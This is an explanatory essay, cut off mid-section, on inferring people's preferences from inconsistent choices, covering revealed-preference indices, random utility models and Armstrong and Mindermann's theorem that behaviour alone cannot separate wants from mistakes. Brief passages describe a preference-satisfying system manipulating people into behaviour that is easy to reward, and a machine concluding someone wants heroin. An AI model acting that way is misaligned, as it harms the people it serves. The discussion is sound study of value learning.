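Both measures have drawbacks. Andrews points out that Afriat's index can equal 1 even when the axiom fails, if an alternative would have cost exactly as much as the bundle the consumer bought. The money pump index avoids this problem, but a tiny change in a purchase can make it jump. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment by Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues on the original article, showed that the mean and median of the money pump index over all violations are hard to compute for large datasets.

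### The closest ranking

An observer who wants to know what someone prefers needs a ranking as well as a score. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a measure that supplies both and works for any finite set of options, with or without prices. For a candidate ranking and one observed choice, it counts the available options that the ranking places above the chosen one. If the ranking is apple, chocolate, bun, from best to worst, and all three are available, the count is 0 if she takes the apple, 1 if she takes the chocolate, and 2 if she takes the bun.

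In symbols, let f(A, a) be the share of observations in which she chose a from the set A. The total for a ranking P is

Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where the sum runs over all observations. The ranking with the lowest total is the closest one, and its total is the swaps index. A total of zero means that the ranking fits every choice. An older method, due to Houtman and Maks, discards as few observations as possible to make the rest consistent. By that method, taking the bun is no worse an error than taking the chocolate, since each costs one observation.

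Apesteguia and Ballester also prove when their method recovers the truth. Suppose a person has a true ranking but sometimes fails to choose by it. The closest ranking is the true one if, for every two options, she chooses the better more often than the worse, counting all the occasions when both were available. (If some sets of options never came up, other rankings may tie with it.)

The proof is short. If a candidate ranking differs from the true one, it must have two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Swapping them changes the total only for occasions when both were available and she chose one of the two. Since she chose the better one more often, the total falls. Repeating this step eventually gives the true ranking.

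Several kinds of error meet the condition. A person might usually take the best option but occasionally pick another at random, or she might misjudge each option's value by a random amount. But the condition can fail if she overlooks options. If her favourite snack is at the back of the shelf, she may rarely notice it, and the ranking closest to her choices may put it below snacks she likes less.

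### Choice with random error

Random misjudgement is the basis of random utility models, in which a person chooses the option with the highest utility *plus* an error that differs from occasion to occasion. If the errors are independent and follow a certain distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, the probability that she chooses option a from a set A is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b in A. The number β says how closely her choices follow her utilities. When β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes ever more likely to choose the best option. For two options, the odds of choosing a over b are exp(β(U(a) − U(b))), so mistakes are common between options of similar value and rare between options that are far apart.

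Suppose a colleague of Mira's picks an apple over chocolate 70% of the time and chocolate over a stale bun 90% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 and 9 to 1. Their logarithms equal β times the difference in utility, which gives about 0.85 between the apple and the chocolate and about 2.20 between the chocolate and the bun. The model also predicts how he would choose between the apple and the bun, which the observer hasn't seen. The odds should be 7/3 × 9, or 21 to 1, so he should pick the apple about 95% of the time.

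These numbers give more than a ranking. The utility gap between chocolate and bun is about 2.6 times the gap between apple and chocolate, although nobody has offered the colleague a gamble. The extra information comes from the assumption about how his errors are distributed, and a different assumption would give a different ratio from the same percentages. Since β appears only as a multiplier of U, we can't tell from his choices whether he has strong preferences and makes large errors or has weak preferences and makes small ones.

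Computer scientists adopted the same idea. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen's *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* presents two algorithms that treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying "true" utility function. An entry on the forum LessWrong describes them as the first algorithms for extracting preferences from such choices.

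The mathematics does not require this interpretation. A random utility model amounts to a mixture of rankings, with each choice following one of them. Regenwetter and colleagues used the same model to test Tversky's cycles, and the academic adviser in their example made no errors when she picked whichever place was nearest that day. Calling one ranking true and the departures from it noise adds a claim about the person that her choice percentages alone cannot support.

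### How consistent people are

If people were wildly inconsistent, looking for the closest utility function would be pointless. The best evidence on how inconsistent people are comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), which reports an experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a spot on a line. The computer drew the line at random, and its slope determined how many red points she gave up for each blue one. The computer then picked one of the accounts, with equal odds, and the points in the other were worth nothing. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid her for it.

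The average efficiency was 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random, and the simulated participants averaged 0.659. About 45% of the real participants scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested for treating someone as close enough to consistent. About 23% of the real participants had no violations, while every simulated participant had at least one.

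Most people did much better than chance, though most also contradicted themselves. In a working-paper version, Choi and colleagues (2013) found higher scores among younger, richer and better-educated participants. They also found that households had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that the scores reflect some skill at making decisions, although the correlation could have other explanations.

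However, a high score doesn't show that someone chose well. A participant who puts all her points in the blue account every time is perfectly consistent, since her choices fit a utility function that depends only on blue points. But the computer is just as likely to pick red, so whenever the red account offers more points, she could get more at the same odds by putting everything there. Twenty-nine participants almost always put everything in one account.

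To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each participant's choices with the two colours swapped, and scored both sets together. This should not lower the score of someone who cares only about the points and the odds, because the colours affect neither. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

### How demanding the tests are

The experiment with two accounts was a hard test, but the same axiom can be very easy to satisfy when there are many goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measured how much of all possible behaviour satisfies it. In an example with two budgets, 82% of the possible pairs of purchases pass when there are two goods, and 95% pass when there are three. They proved that for a fixed number of shopping trips, under mild conditions on prices, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as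 the number of goods grows.

A shopper who spreads her money at random over many goods will almost never contradict herself. In any contradictory cycle of purchases, there must be at least one bundle she could have afforded at prices that were higher on average, relative to her budget, than when she bought it. This is possible only if the bundle consists largely of the few goods that were cheap at those higher average prices, and random spending almost never produces such a bundle.

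Crawford and Tian ran simulations with prices that varied about as much as those in supermarket records from Denver. With ten trips and eleven goods, shoppers who chose at random satisfied the axiom at least 95% of the time. With fifty trips, it took twenty goods to reach the same figure. Even in the Dutch experiment, 60% of random behaviour would have satisfied the axiom if there had been twenty accounts. Consistency in ordinary shopping data, which cover many goods, is therefore weak evidence that shoppers are maximising a utility function.

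With 24 goods and ten shopping trips, almost all random behaviour satisfies the axiom. One remedy is to assume more about the shopper, for instance that her ranking of foods doesn't depend on which clothes she buys. If the purchases must also be consistent within each of six groups of four goods, at most about 7% of random behaviour passes. But a shopper may fail this stricter test just because she cares how goods from different groups go together.

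Researchers have run similar tests on language models, which can cheaply answer thousands of invented budget problems. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave such problems to GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and found average efficiencies above 0.997, higher than people reach in comparable experiments. However, these problems had only two goods and few budgets. Wen (2025) found that models became much less consistent when they answered as a "biotechnology expert" or an "economist". In tests of choices between gambles, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility, but Ajayi and colleagues (2026) later found substantial incoherence in stress tests.

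Andrews recommends testing a model within one fixed role at a time, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. But he counts it as a violation when rewording a problem changes the model's answers. The score therefore depends on which differences between situations the observer treats as relevant, as it does with people.

### Mira's ten choices

Suppose an observer has seen Mira choose between the apple and the chocolate ten times. She took the apple all seven times she ordered a week ahead and the chocolate all three times she chose on the day. A ranking with the apple first conflicts with three of the ten choices and a ranking with the chocolate first conflicts with seven, so the closest ranking has the apple first, and the swaps index is 0.3. The random-choice model also gives the apple the higher utility. It fits best when the odds of choosing the apple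 are 7 to 3, so β times the apple's advantage in utility is about 0.85.

If the observer had instead seen three orders a week ahead and seven choices on the day, every number would be the same with the snacks exchanged. Chocolate would rank first, with a swaps index of 0.3 and an advantage of 0.85. Mira and her behaviour in each situation would be unchanged, so the ranking would differ only because the observer watched her at different times.

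More data won't help, because with 700 orders a week ahead and 300 choices on the day, the observer would still put the apple first and would be far more certain of it. A low swaps index doesn't rule out a mistake either, though Apesteguia and Ballester suggest that it makes the closest ranking more credible. An observer who sees only Mira's advance orders will find an index of 0 and put the apple first, while one who sees only her choices on the day will also find 0 but put the chocolate first.

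This doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes that Mira chooses the better snack more often than the worse one. If she truly prefers the apple, her choices meet this condition when most of those observed were made a week ahead, and break it when most were made on the day itself. To know that the condition holds, the observer would already have to know which snack she truly prefers.

Choosing a fairer sample does not solve his problem either. If he gives the two situations equal weight, the rankings tie. If he weights them by how often they occur in Mira's life, the result depends on how the office canteen takes orders. Suppose the canteen has been taking most orders in advance and then stops. The ranking closest to Mira's choices will now put the chocolate first, though only the form she fills in has changed.

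But her departures from either ranking are systematic. Choi and colleagues (2013) distinguish slips, such as miscalculating a payoff or clicking in the wrong place, from inconsistencies that arise when utility depends on something the observer has left out, such as time. Random slips in both directions tend to cancel out as observations accumulate, but a timing effect that always pushes choices in the same direction does not.

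### When the noise is only noise

Treating inconsistency as noise is defensible in many ordinary cases. People misread labels, press the wrong button and lose concentration, and such errors have little to do with the options on offer. In the Dutch experiment, the researchers allowed for slightly imprecise mouse movements, and there is no reason to look for a hidden preference behind those. Apesteguia and Ballester's condition also doesn't require errors to be purely random. Even systematic biases are harmless if they favour the worse option in some situations and the better one in others, as long as the better one is chosen more often overall.

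Noise models can also be useful when all we want is a prediction. If the canteen goes on taking 70% of its orders in advance, it can use a model that gives the apple a probability of 0.7 to work out how many apples to buy. Assuming consistency can improve forecasts too. Andrews, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied the generalised axiom, and it became substantially better at predicting what consumers would choose.

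But the canteen's forecast is right only on average. The model gives the apple a 70% chance on every occasion, while Mira always chooses it when ordering a week ahead and never on the day. If the canteen stops taking advance orders and still relies on the model, it will have a lot of apples left over.

An observer who has recorded the timing can discover this without knowing anything about Mira's mind. If her three departures from "apple first" had fallen at random among the ten occasions, they would have had a 1 in 120 chance of landing on exactly the three choices made on the day. He should conclude that they are probably not random and let her utilities depend on when she chooses. His predictions will then be very good, but he will again have a separate ranking for each setting.

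## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Suppose the observer has such good records of Mira that he can predict what she will do in any situation. He knows which snack she will choose a week ahead or on the day, before lunch or after it, alone or in front of her doctor. He still doesn't know which of these choices get her what she wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that he cannot work this out from her behaviour, however much of it he sees, and that looking for the simplest explanation won't help either.

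### Planners and decompositions

A policy, written π, gives the action a person takes in every situation. If we leave out the stale bun and consider only the two situations we know about, Mira's policy is

π(ahead) = apple, π(day) = chocolate.

A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning use reward functions where economists use utility functions. When an agent takes many actions in a row, its rewards add up. But Mira makes one choice at a time, so her reward for a snack is its utility.

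A planner p takes in a reward function R and produces a policy. It stands for everything that comes between wanting and doing, including skill, habit, bias and weakness of will. A perfectly rational planner produces the policy that earns the most reward, and other planners produce policies that earn less. A decomposition of a policy π is a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

A planner specifies what a person would do under every reward function, including those she doesn't have. If Mira gives in to temptation, her planner specifies what she would do if she wanted the apple and what she would do if she wanted the chocolate. Her policy covers only what she does given the wants she has, so even a complete record of her behaviour leaves most of her planner undetermined.

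Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is trivial, as they say, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem means that Mira's behaviour is compatible with any wants. For example, she might love stale buns above everything else and have a planner that never leads her to take one.

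The second part of the theorem says that if a planner can produce π from some reward function, then there is a reward function that fits π under that planner. This is true by definition, but it should worry an observer who chooses a planner in advance. If that planner can produce Mira's behaviour, he will find a reward function that fits it, and he cannot tell from the fit whether he chose the wrong planner.

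### Five readings of Mira

Here are five decompositions of Mira's policy. The numbers are her rewards for the apple and the chocolate, in that order.

| What she wants | Rewards ahead | Rewards on the day | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Takes the apple ahead and the chocolate on the day, whatever the rewards |
| To do exactly what she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the snack with the higher reward |
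| To do the opposite of what she does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the snack with the lower reward |
| The apple, but she gives in | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward ahead, but always the chocolate on the day |
| The chocolate, but she tries to look sensible | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Always takes the apple ahead, but the higher reward on the day |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three explanations degenerate. They can be built for any policy, and they add no information about the person beyond her policy. The planner in the second row is called greedy because it maximises only the immediate reward, and the third row's planner is its reverse. The last two rows are explanations Mira's friends might give.

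All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but they imply different ways to help her. If the first is right, nothing anyone does for her matters. If the second is right, her friends should leave her alone, and if the third is right, they should swap her snack every time. If she wants the apple, they should hide the chocolate on the day, and if she wants the chocolate, they should quietly cancel her apple order.

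The same motive can also be placed in either the planner or the reward. Looking sensible may be one of the things Mira wants, although the last row treats her concern with it as interfering with her wants. If she does want it, it belongs in her reward function. If it also matters more to her than the taste of chocolate, the apple is the better choice when she orders ahead. Her rewards then look like those in the second row, and she has made no mistake.

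An observer could try to work out which reading is most probable. Suppose he thinks that Mira wants either the apple or the chocolate and has one of the planners in the last two rows, which gives four combinations. If she wanted the chocolate and tended to give in, she would take the chocolate both times. If she wanted the apple and tried to look sensible, she would take the apple both times. Her behaviour rules out these two combinations and leaves the two in the table.

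Both of the remaining combinations predict exactly what she does, so the odds between them stay where they were before he saw anything. If he started out thinking that the two wants were equally likely, and that people give in nine times as often as they try to look sensible, he will end up 90% sure that she wants the apple. A colleague who started with the opposite view of people will end up 90% sure that she wants the chocolate. Watching her for another year won't bring them any closer. In general, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

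P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this has no value until the observer supplies P(p), his view of how people turn wants into actions.

### The cost of a wrong guess

A cautious helper might give up on learning what Mira wants and look for a way of treating her that works tolerably well whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a limit on how well he can do from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive unreliable information about their rewards. One of its examples is a household robot that observes a high reward when it stands in the shower. The robot may suspect that this reading is false and bake cakes instead, but without further information, the reading for cakes could just as well be the false one.

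The regret of a policy is the difference between the most reward anyone could have obtained and the reward the policy obtains. Let h be the helper's policy. The theorem is that

max Reg(h, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(h′, R),

where the maximum on the left runs over all reward functions and the one on the right runs over all reward functions and all policies h′. In other words, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which he does at least half as badly as anyone could do under any reward function.

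To prove this, take the reward function with the largest gap between what the best and worst policies earn. Let the best policy earn M and the worst earn m, so the largest possible regret is M − m. If the helper's policy earns v, his regret is M − v. Now reverse the sign of every reward. The worst policy becomes the best and earns −m, while the helper's earns −v, so his regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one must be at least half of that. Mira's behaviour fits both reward functions, so he can't tell from it which regret he faces.

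For example, suppose the helper serves Mira one snack, and she values the apple at either 1 or −1 and the chocolate at 0. If he always serves the apple, his regret is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If he tosses a coin, his expected regret is ½ in both cases, and no other policy guarantees less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly proves that when the possible reward functions are varied enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under one of them.

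The bound concerns the worst case and treats every reward function as possible. A helper who could dismiss the idea that Mira hates whatever she eats would do much better, and most people would dismiss it at once. But they would need a reason other than her behaviour, and simplicity seems the obvious candidate. In the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one conference referee found little new in the bound itself and advised the authors to put more weight on their argument about simplicity.

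### Why simplicity does not help

The sun has risen every day so far. That evidence fits both "it always rises" and "it rises every day until next Tuesday", but we prefer the first because it is simpler. This preference for simpler hypotheses, called Occam's razor, resolves many problems of this kind, and it seems that it should also rule out a hypothesis as contrived as a planner that ignores wants.

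To apply the razor, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that fully describes something. A million nines have a short description because a program can print a nine in a loop, but a million digits from a random source almost certainly have a long one because the program has to list nearly all of them. K(x) denotes the description length of x.

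Any decomposition of π gives us π if we run the planner on the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

No decomposition can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. But a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a degenerate decomposition. For the first one, it adds a planner that ignores its input and returns π, along with a reward of zero for everything. For the second, it adds a planner that searches for the highest number and a reward function that returns 1 if the action is the one in π and 0 otherwise. The third is the second with both signs reversed. So for each of them,

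K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Put together, the two inequalities show that the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest decomposition there is.

A similar argument applies to a pair and its negation. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its reverse. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

so the negated pair fits the same policy. Its program needs only two more changes of sign. Negating it again gives the original pair, so neither can be much longer than the other.

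One reading of Mira's behaviour is that she wants the apple but gives in to the chocolate. Under the negated reading, she dislikes the apple. When she orders ahead, her planner picks the snack she likes less, which is the apple, and on the day it picks the chocolate regardless of what she likes. This is a bizarre description of a person, but it is hardly any longer than the sensible one.

These proofs depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions above, from any pair to a degenerate pair or to its own negation, add at most a small number of bits, c. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum, and any pair is within c bits of its negation.

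### What remains a conjecture

It doesn't follow that the sensible decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones. If it were the simplest of all, Occam's razor would still pick it, though perhaps by a small margin. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is considerably more complex, but they present this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

Their main argument is that a sensible decomposition contains a lot of information about mistakes. If Mira wants the apple, she makes no mistake when she orders ahead, but loses 1 on the day. If she wants the chocolate, the reverse is true. In the degenerate decompositions she is either never mistaken or always mistaken, which takes almost no space to write down. For a whole human life, the list of mistakes would be long and irregular. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how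 much those people were willing to pay for various goods. A sensible decomposition would have to specify how strong this effect is, for which people, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that the policy does not determine these details. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais gambles in 1974, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. Another study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A sensible decomposition of Mira's policy therefore also reflects the culture and opinions of the person who writes it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) later argued in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that the planner and the reward function together contain strictly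 more information than the policy does.

But a program can contain extra information without being longer. The shortest way to describe every move a chess program makes is probably to write out its rule for scoring positions and its procedure for searching ahead. This decomposition contains more information than the list of moves, because it also determines which moves are errors by the program's own scoring rule. If people resemble chess programs in this respect, the shortest program for Mira's behaviour may already contain her real wants and her real planner, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to include that program.

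Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour. This is weak evidence, since nobody has found a short program that predicts human behaviour either. A referee of an earlier version complained that the paper didn't justify its assumption about complexity, but the reply persuaded the referee. The conjecture seems plausible to the extent that a human brain, unlike a chess program, doesn't store its goals separately from its search procedure.

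The size of c matters too. The same referee pointed out that if c is large, a huge number of decompositions count as "among the simplest". Even a small c can matter, because a common way of turning description length into probability halves the probability for every extra bit. If negating a pair adds ten bits, the original is about a thousand times as probable as its negation. Simplicity would then strongly favour one of them, but which one would depend on details of the language that seem unrelated to whether Mira likes apples, such as whether it has a shorter command for finding the highest number or the lowest.

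### Changing the language or the measure

Because simplicity depends on the language, a critic could object that Occam's razor does give the right answer in some languages. In one invented language, for example, the program "0" produces the sensible decomposition of Mira's policy and every other decomposition takes a billion symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such languages exist and that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable one. But the designer of this language would have to know the sensible decomposition before assigning it the symbol "0", so Occam's razor would only return the opinion about Mira that he had built in.

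Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising programs that take a long time to run does not rule out a planner that ignores wants, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple allows a reward of zero for everything, which is as simple as possible. Requiring only the planner to be simple allows the greedy planner, which is also very simple.

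Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate decompositions but allows mixtures of them. For instance, Mira might want nothing when she orders ahead and choose the apple regardless, then on the day have a reward of 1 for the chocolate and choose greedily. Also, the only obvious reason to require a person's wants to be about as complex as her weaknesses is that this would rule out some unwelcome answers.

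### Ambiguity that more observations can remove

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had long known that behaviour leaves rewards uncertain. Suppose a man walks every morning to a corner with a bakery and a bank. Even an observer who assumes that he acts sensibly can't tell which one he is going to. But if he goes out whenever the bakery is open and stays at home when it is closed, the observer can conclude that he wants bread.

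Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of uncertainty experimental and show that an observer can remove it by watching the agent in enough different environments. Representational uncertainty, as they call it, always remains, because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary and an agent that is indifferent between all actions could behave in any way.

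An observer who can assume a suitable planner can learn even more. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that the agent chooses with a known kind of randomness, closely related to the random-choice formula we used to find the gap between chocolate and bun. They prove that the observer can recover the agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment with two different rates of discounting the future.

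All of these results take the planner as given. The man at the corner might dislike bread but go to the bakery only when it is open, because he always does the opposite of what he wants. If so, he will do the same in every other town the observer takes him to. The decompositions of Mira's behaviour already fit what she does in every situation, so no new situation could separate them.

An observer can assume a planner that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) think it is practically impossible to capture the true relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour in a simple model, so in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* they worked out exactly how far an agent's behaviour may depart from the standard models before an observer who uses those models draws faulty conclusions about its rewards. The observer can use their conditions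 to determine how much error is tolerable, but he still needs some other reason to think that his error is no larger than that.

Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the difficulty of inferring rewards from demonstrations as one reason to collect people's feedback instead. An answer to a question is also an action, so it is already part of the policy. When Mira tells her colleague that she prefers the apple, she may be reporting what she wants or trying to look sensible again. Her answer is evidence of what she wants only if we assume something about how she comes to give it.

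### Perfectly rational people

In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that we can never tell from choices alone which situations make people better off, even if people are perfectly rational. Their conclusion parallels Armstrong and Mindermann's, but it implies that the difficulty does not come only from human irrationality.

Let h(x | X) be how well off a person is when she takes option x from a menu X. Being rational means taking the option with the highest h from every menu. One theorem is that for any record of choices, and any menu Z in that record, there is a function h that fits every choice and makes Z the menu that leaves her best off.

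Suppose a utility function gives 1 to the option she takes from each menu and 0 to the others. If we add 10 to everything on menu Z, the option she took is still the best on each menu, but she is now better off with Z than with any other menu. Her choices show only how options on the same menu compare, so we can't use them to rank the menus.

Kőszegi and Rabin give the extreme example of a person who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option. If she can choose between death and cake, she takes the cake, because she likes death only when it is unavoidable. Letting her choose between a menu with only death and a menu with both doesn't reveal this preference either. Being able to choose the menu makes death avoidable, so she picks the one with cake.

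Nobody believes this about anyone, but the same structure appears in ordinary life. Suppose that on the day, Mira is best off when the canteen has only apples. When it has both snacks, the chocolate tempts her, and she is better off eating it than resisting it. In numbers, this could be

h(apple | apple only) = 3, h(chocolate | both) = 2, h(apple | both) = 1.

If an economist tested her by offering to remove the chocolate, she might refuse because accepting would make her feel weak, even though she would have been glad if the canteen had run out. She would then behave exactly like someone who simply likes chocolate, or someone who wrongly expects to resist it. Kőszegi and Rabin note in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that simple choices cannot distinguish this kind of naivety from a rational dislike of restricting one's own options.

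Behaviour may be a poor guide to what people want when their choices affect others. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may mind coming out behind a great deal, but choose the unequal split because they would feel even worse about costing the stranger $15. They might have been happier if someone else had imposed the equal split.

Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary, so a choice may be a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin assume a perfectly rational planner but let the value of an option depend on what else was available. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that an apple is worth the same on every menu. Kőszegi and Rabin think such assumptions are often reasonable, and they don't want economists to stop drawing conclusions about welfare. But they object that economists make these assumptions without noticing that no choice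 could establish them.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions. They concern what counts as rational or what people are likely to want, and an observer cannot get them from behaviour. One example from Gorman and Armstrong is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values should count for more than her tastes when the two conflict.

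Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits well if the reward function is supposed to describe what would be good for Mira, but less well if her wants are mental states that cause her behaviour. In that case, the premise that people often give in to temptation is a factual claim about how minds work, even though her choices alone can't test it.

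Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman who bets on coin flips. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The second bet is better for anyone who thinks the coin is fair, and she would choose it before any flips. After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake. If we add the modest assumption that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, we can infer that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

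We can then learn which fruit she prefers. After three heads, she chooses a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she must prefer four oranges to five apples. An observer who assumed her beliefs were accurate would find this choice baffling, because both bets give her an even chance of apples or oranges, and she took the one with less fruit. Someone could still insist that she is rational and enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it is psychologically odd and doesn't help us predict anything else.

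Advertising shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Suppose a campaign leads Mira to buy chocolate every day. In one decomposition, she is choosing rationally and her wants in this new situation favour chocolate. In another, she wants what she always wanted and the campaign has overridden her planner. Both fit, because her policy covers every situation, including those in which someone manipulates her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system designed to satisfy people's preferences could exploit the first reading by pushing people into behaviour that is easy to reward and then counting the result as a success.

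### How people manage to understand each other

People judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Most of Mira's friends would probably say that she wants the apple and gives in to temptation, and none would say that she wants nothing. This agreement might seem to show that there must be some way to infer wants from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as well as to machines, so Mira's friends must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observing behaviour. This seems right. Her friends have felt temptation themselves and assume that her mind works like theirs. The assumption may be excellent, but they can't check it by watching her, because everything she does also fits the other readings. Philosophers have also asked, however, whether some charity of this kind is part of what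 it means to interpret a person.

Agreement about what someone wants shows only that people share assumptions, which may be false. If everyone in an office believed that only impulsive choices reveal what people want, they would all agree that Mira wants the chocolate. People also tend to agree most in easy cases. Nobody thinks that a man who trips on the stairs wanted to fall, but people who agree about him may disagree about the Allais gambles or about Mira.

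### Whether this is just underdetermination

Any body of evidence fits more than one theory, and scientists don't usually worry about it. If that is all Armstrong and Mindermann have found, it may seem no more troubling for psychology than for physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post following up their paper, addresses this with a comparison. Suppose that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations of general relativity require. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but it makes no practical difference which is true, since an engineer could use either to put a satellite into orbit.

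Theories of a person's preferences can make identical predictions but imply opposite actions. In the discussion below the post, a commenter imagines a machine that watches someone drink coffee every morning and never try heroin. The machine might conclude that she doesn't really want coffee and drinks it out of weakness. It might also conclude that she really wants heroin, since she would act as if she wanted it once she had tried some, and that not trying it is a mistake. Both theories could predict everything she does, but the second would lead the machine to give her heroin.

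A critic could answer that physicists also want to know what *would* happen in other circumstances, which they can't learn from a contrived law that simply lists all actual events. But physicists can often create those circumstances and look. To do the same with Mira, an experimenter would have to change what she wants while leaving her planner alone. He might feed her apples until she is sick of them and then see whether she still orders one ahead. If she does, this seems to favour the theory that she orders apples to look sensible. But to infer this, we have to assume that the apples changed her wants without affecting her planner. Most of us would accept that, though her behaviour can't confirm it.

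So the objection is right that the logical problem is general. It is more troubling here because the choice between theories has practical consequences, and the experiments that would decide between them depend on assumptions of the kind in dispute.

### Looking inside

The theorems concern behaviour, and two people can behave alike for different reasons. *Learning human preferences*, another forum post, uses the term "black-box knowledge" for knowing only what an agent would do. An observer might do better if he could also see how the agent works internally.

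Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and the better hand wins. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

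If we could read the program that Alice runs, we might be able to tell whether she wants to win. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand. If she then calls with the better hand and folds with the worse one, we would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume a lot about how people like Alice behave.

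Reading the program also requires us to assume that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning. A programmer can write such labels into the code, but a brain has none, so someone examining it would have to decide which parts to call beliefs, which to call wants, and which to call the machinery that turns them into action.

Still, inner evidence can rule out decompositions that behaviour can't. If preferences are mental states that cause choices, it is the right kind of evidence. An observer who found that Mira's brain compares the two snacks before each choice could reject the theory that she takes them without wanting anything. He might also find that two processes affect her choices, one that always favours the apple and another that favours the chocolate and becomes stronger when the chocolate is close. He would then know much more about why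 she switches, but he would still have to decide whether the second process is part of what she wants or interferes with it.

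## Inferring preferences through a model of how people err

Someone who knows that a clock is ten minutes fast can still use it to tell the time. Similarly, an observer who knows how Mira errs could infer what she wants from her choices. The impossibility theorem shows that he cannot learn how she errs from her behaviour alone, but he may be willing to assume a model of her errors. Psychologists and economists have studied one form of error that fits her behaviour well.

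### Hyperbolic discounting

Suppose the chocolate is worth 6 to Mira and she enjoys it at once. The apple is worth 10, but its benefit comes a day later, when she feels better for having eaten it. According to a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d days away has a present value of

value = amount / (1 + d).

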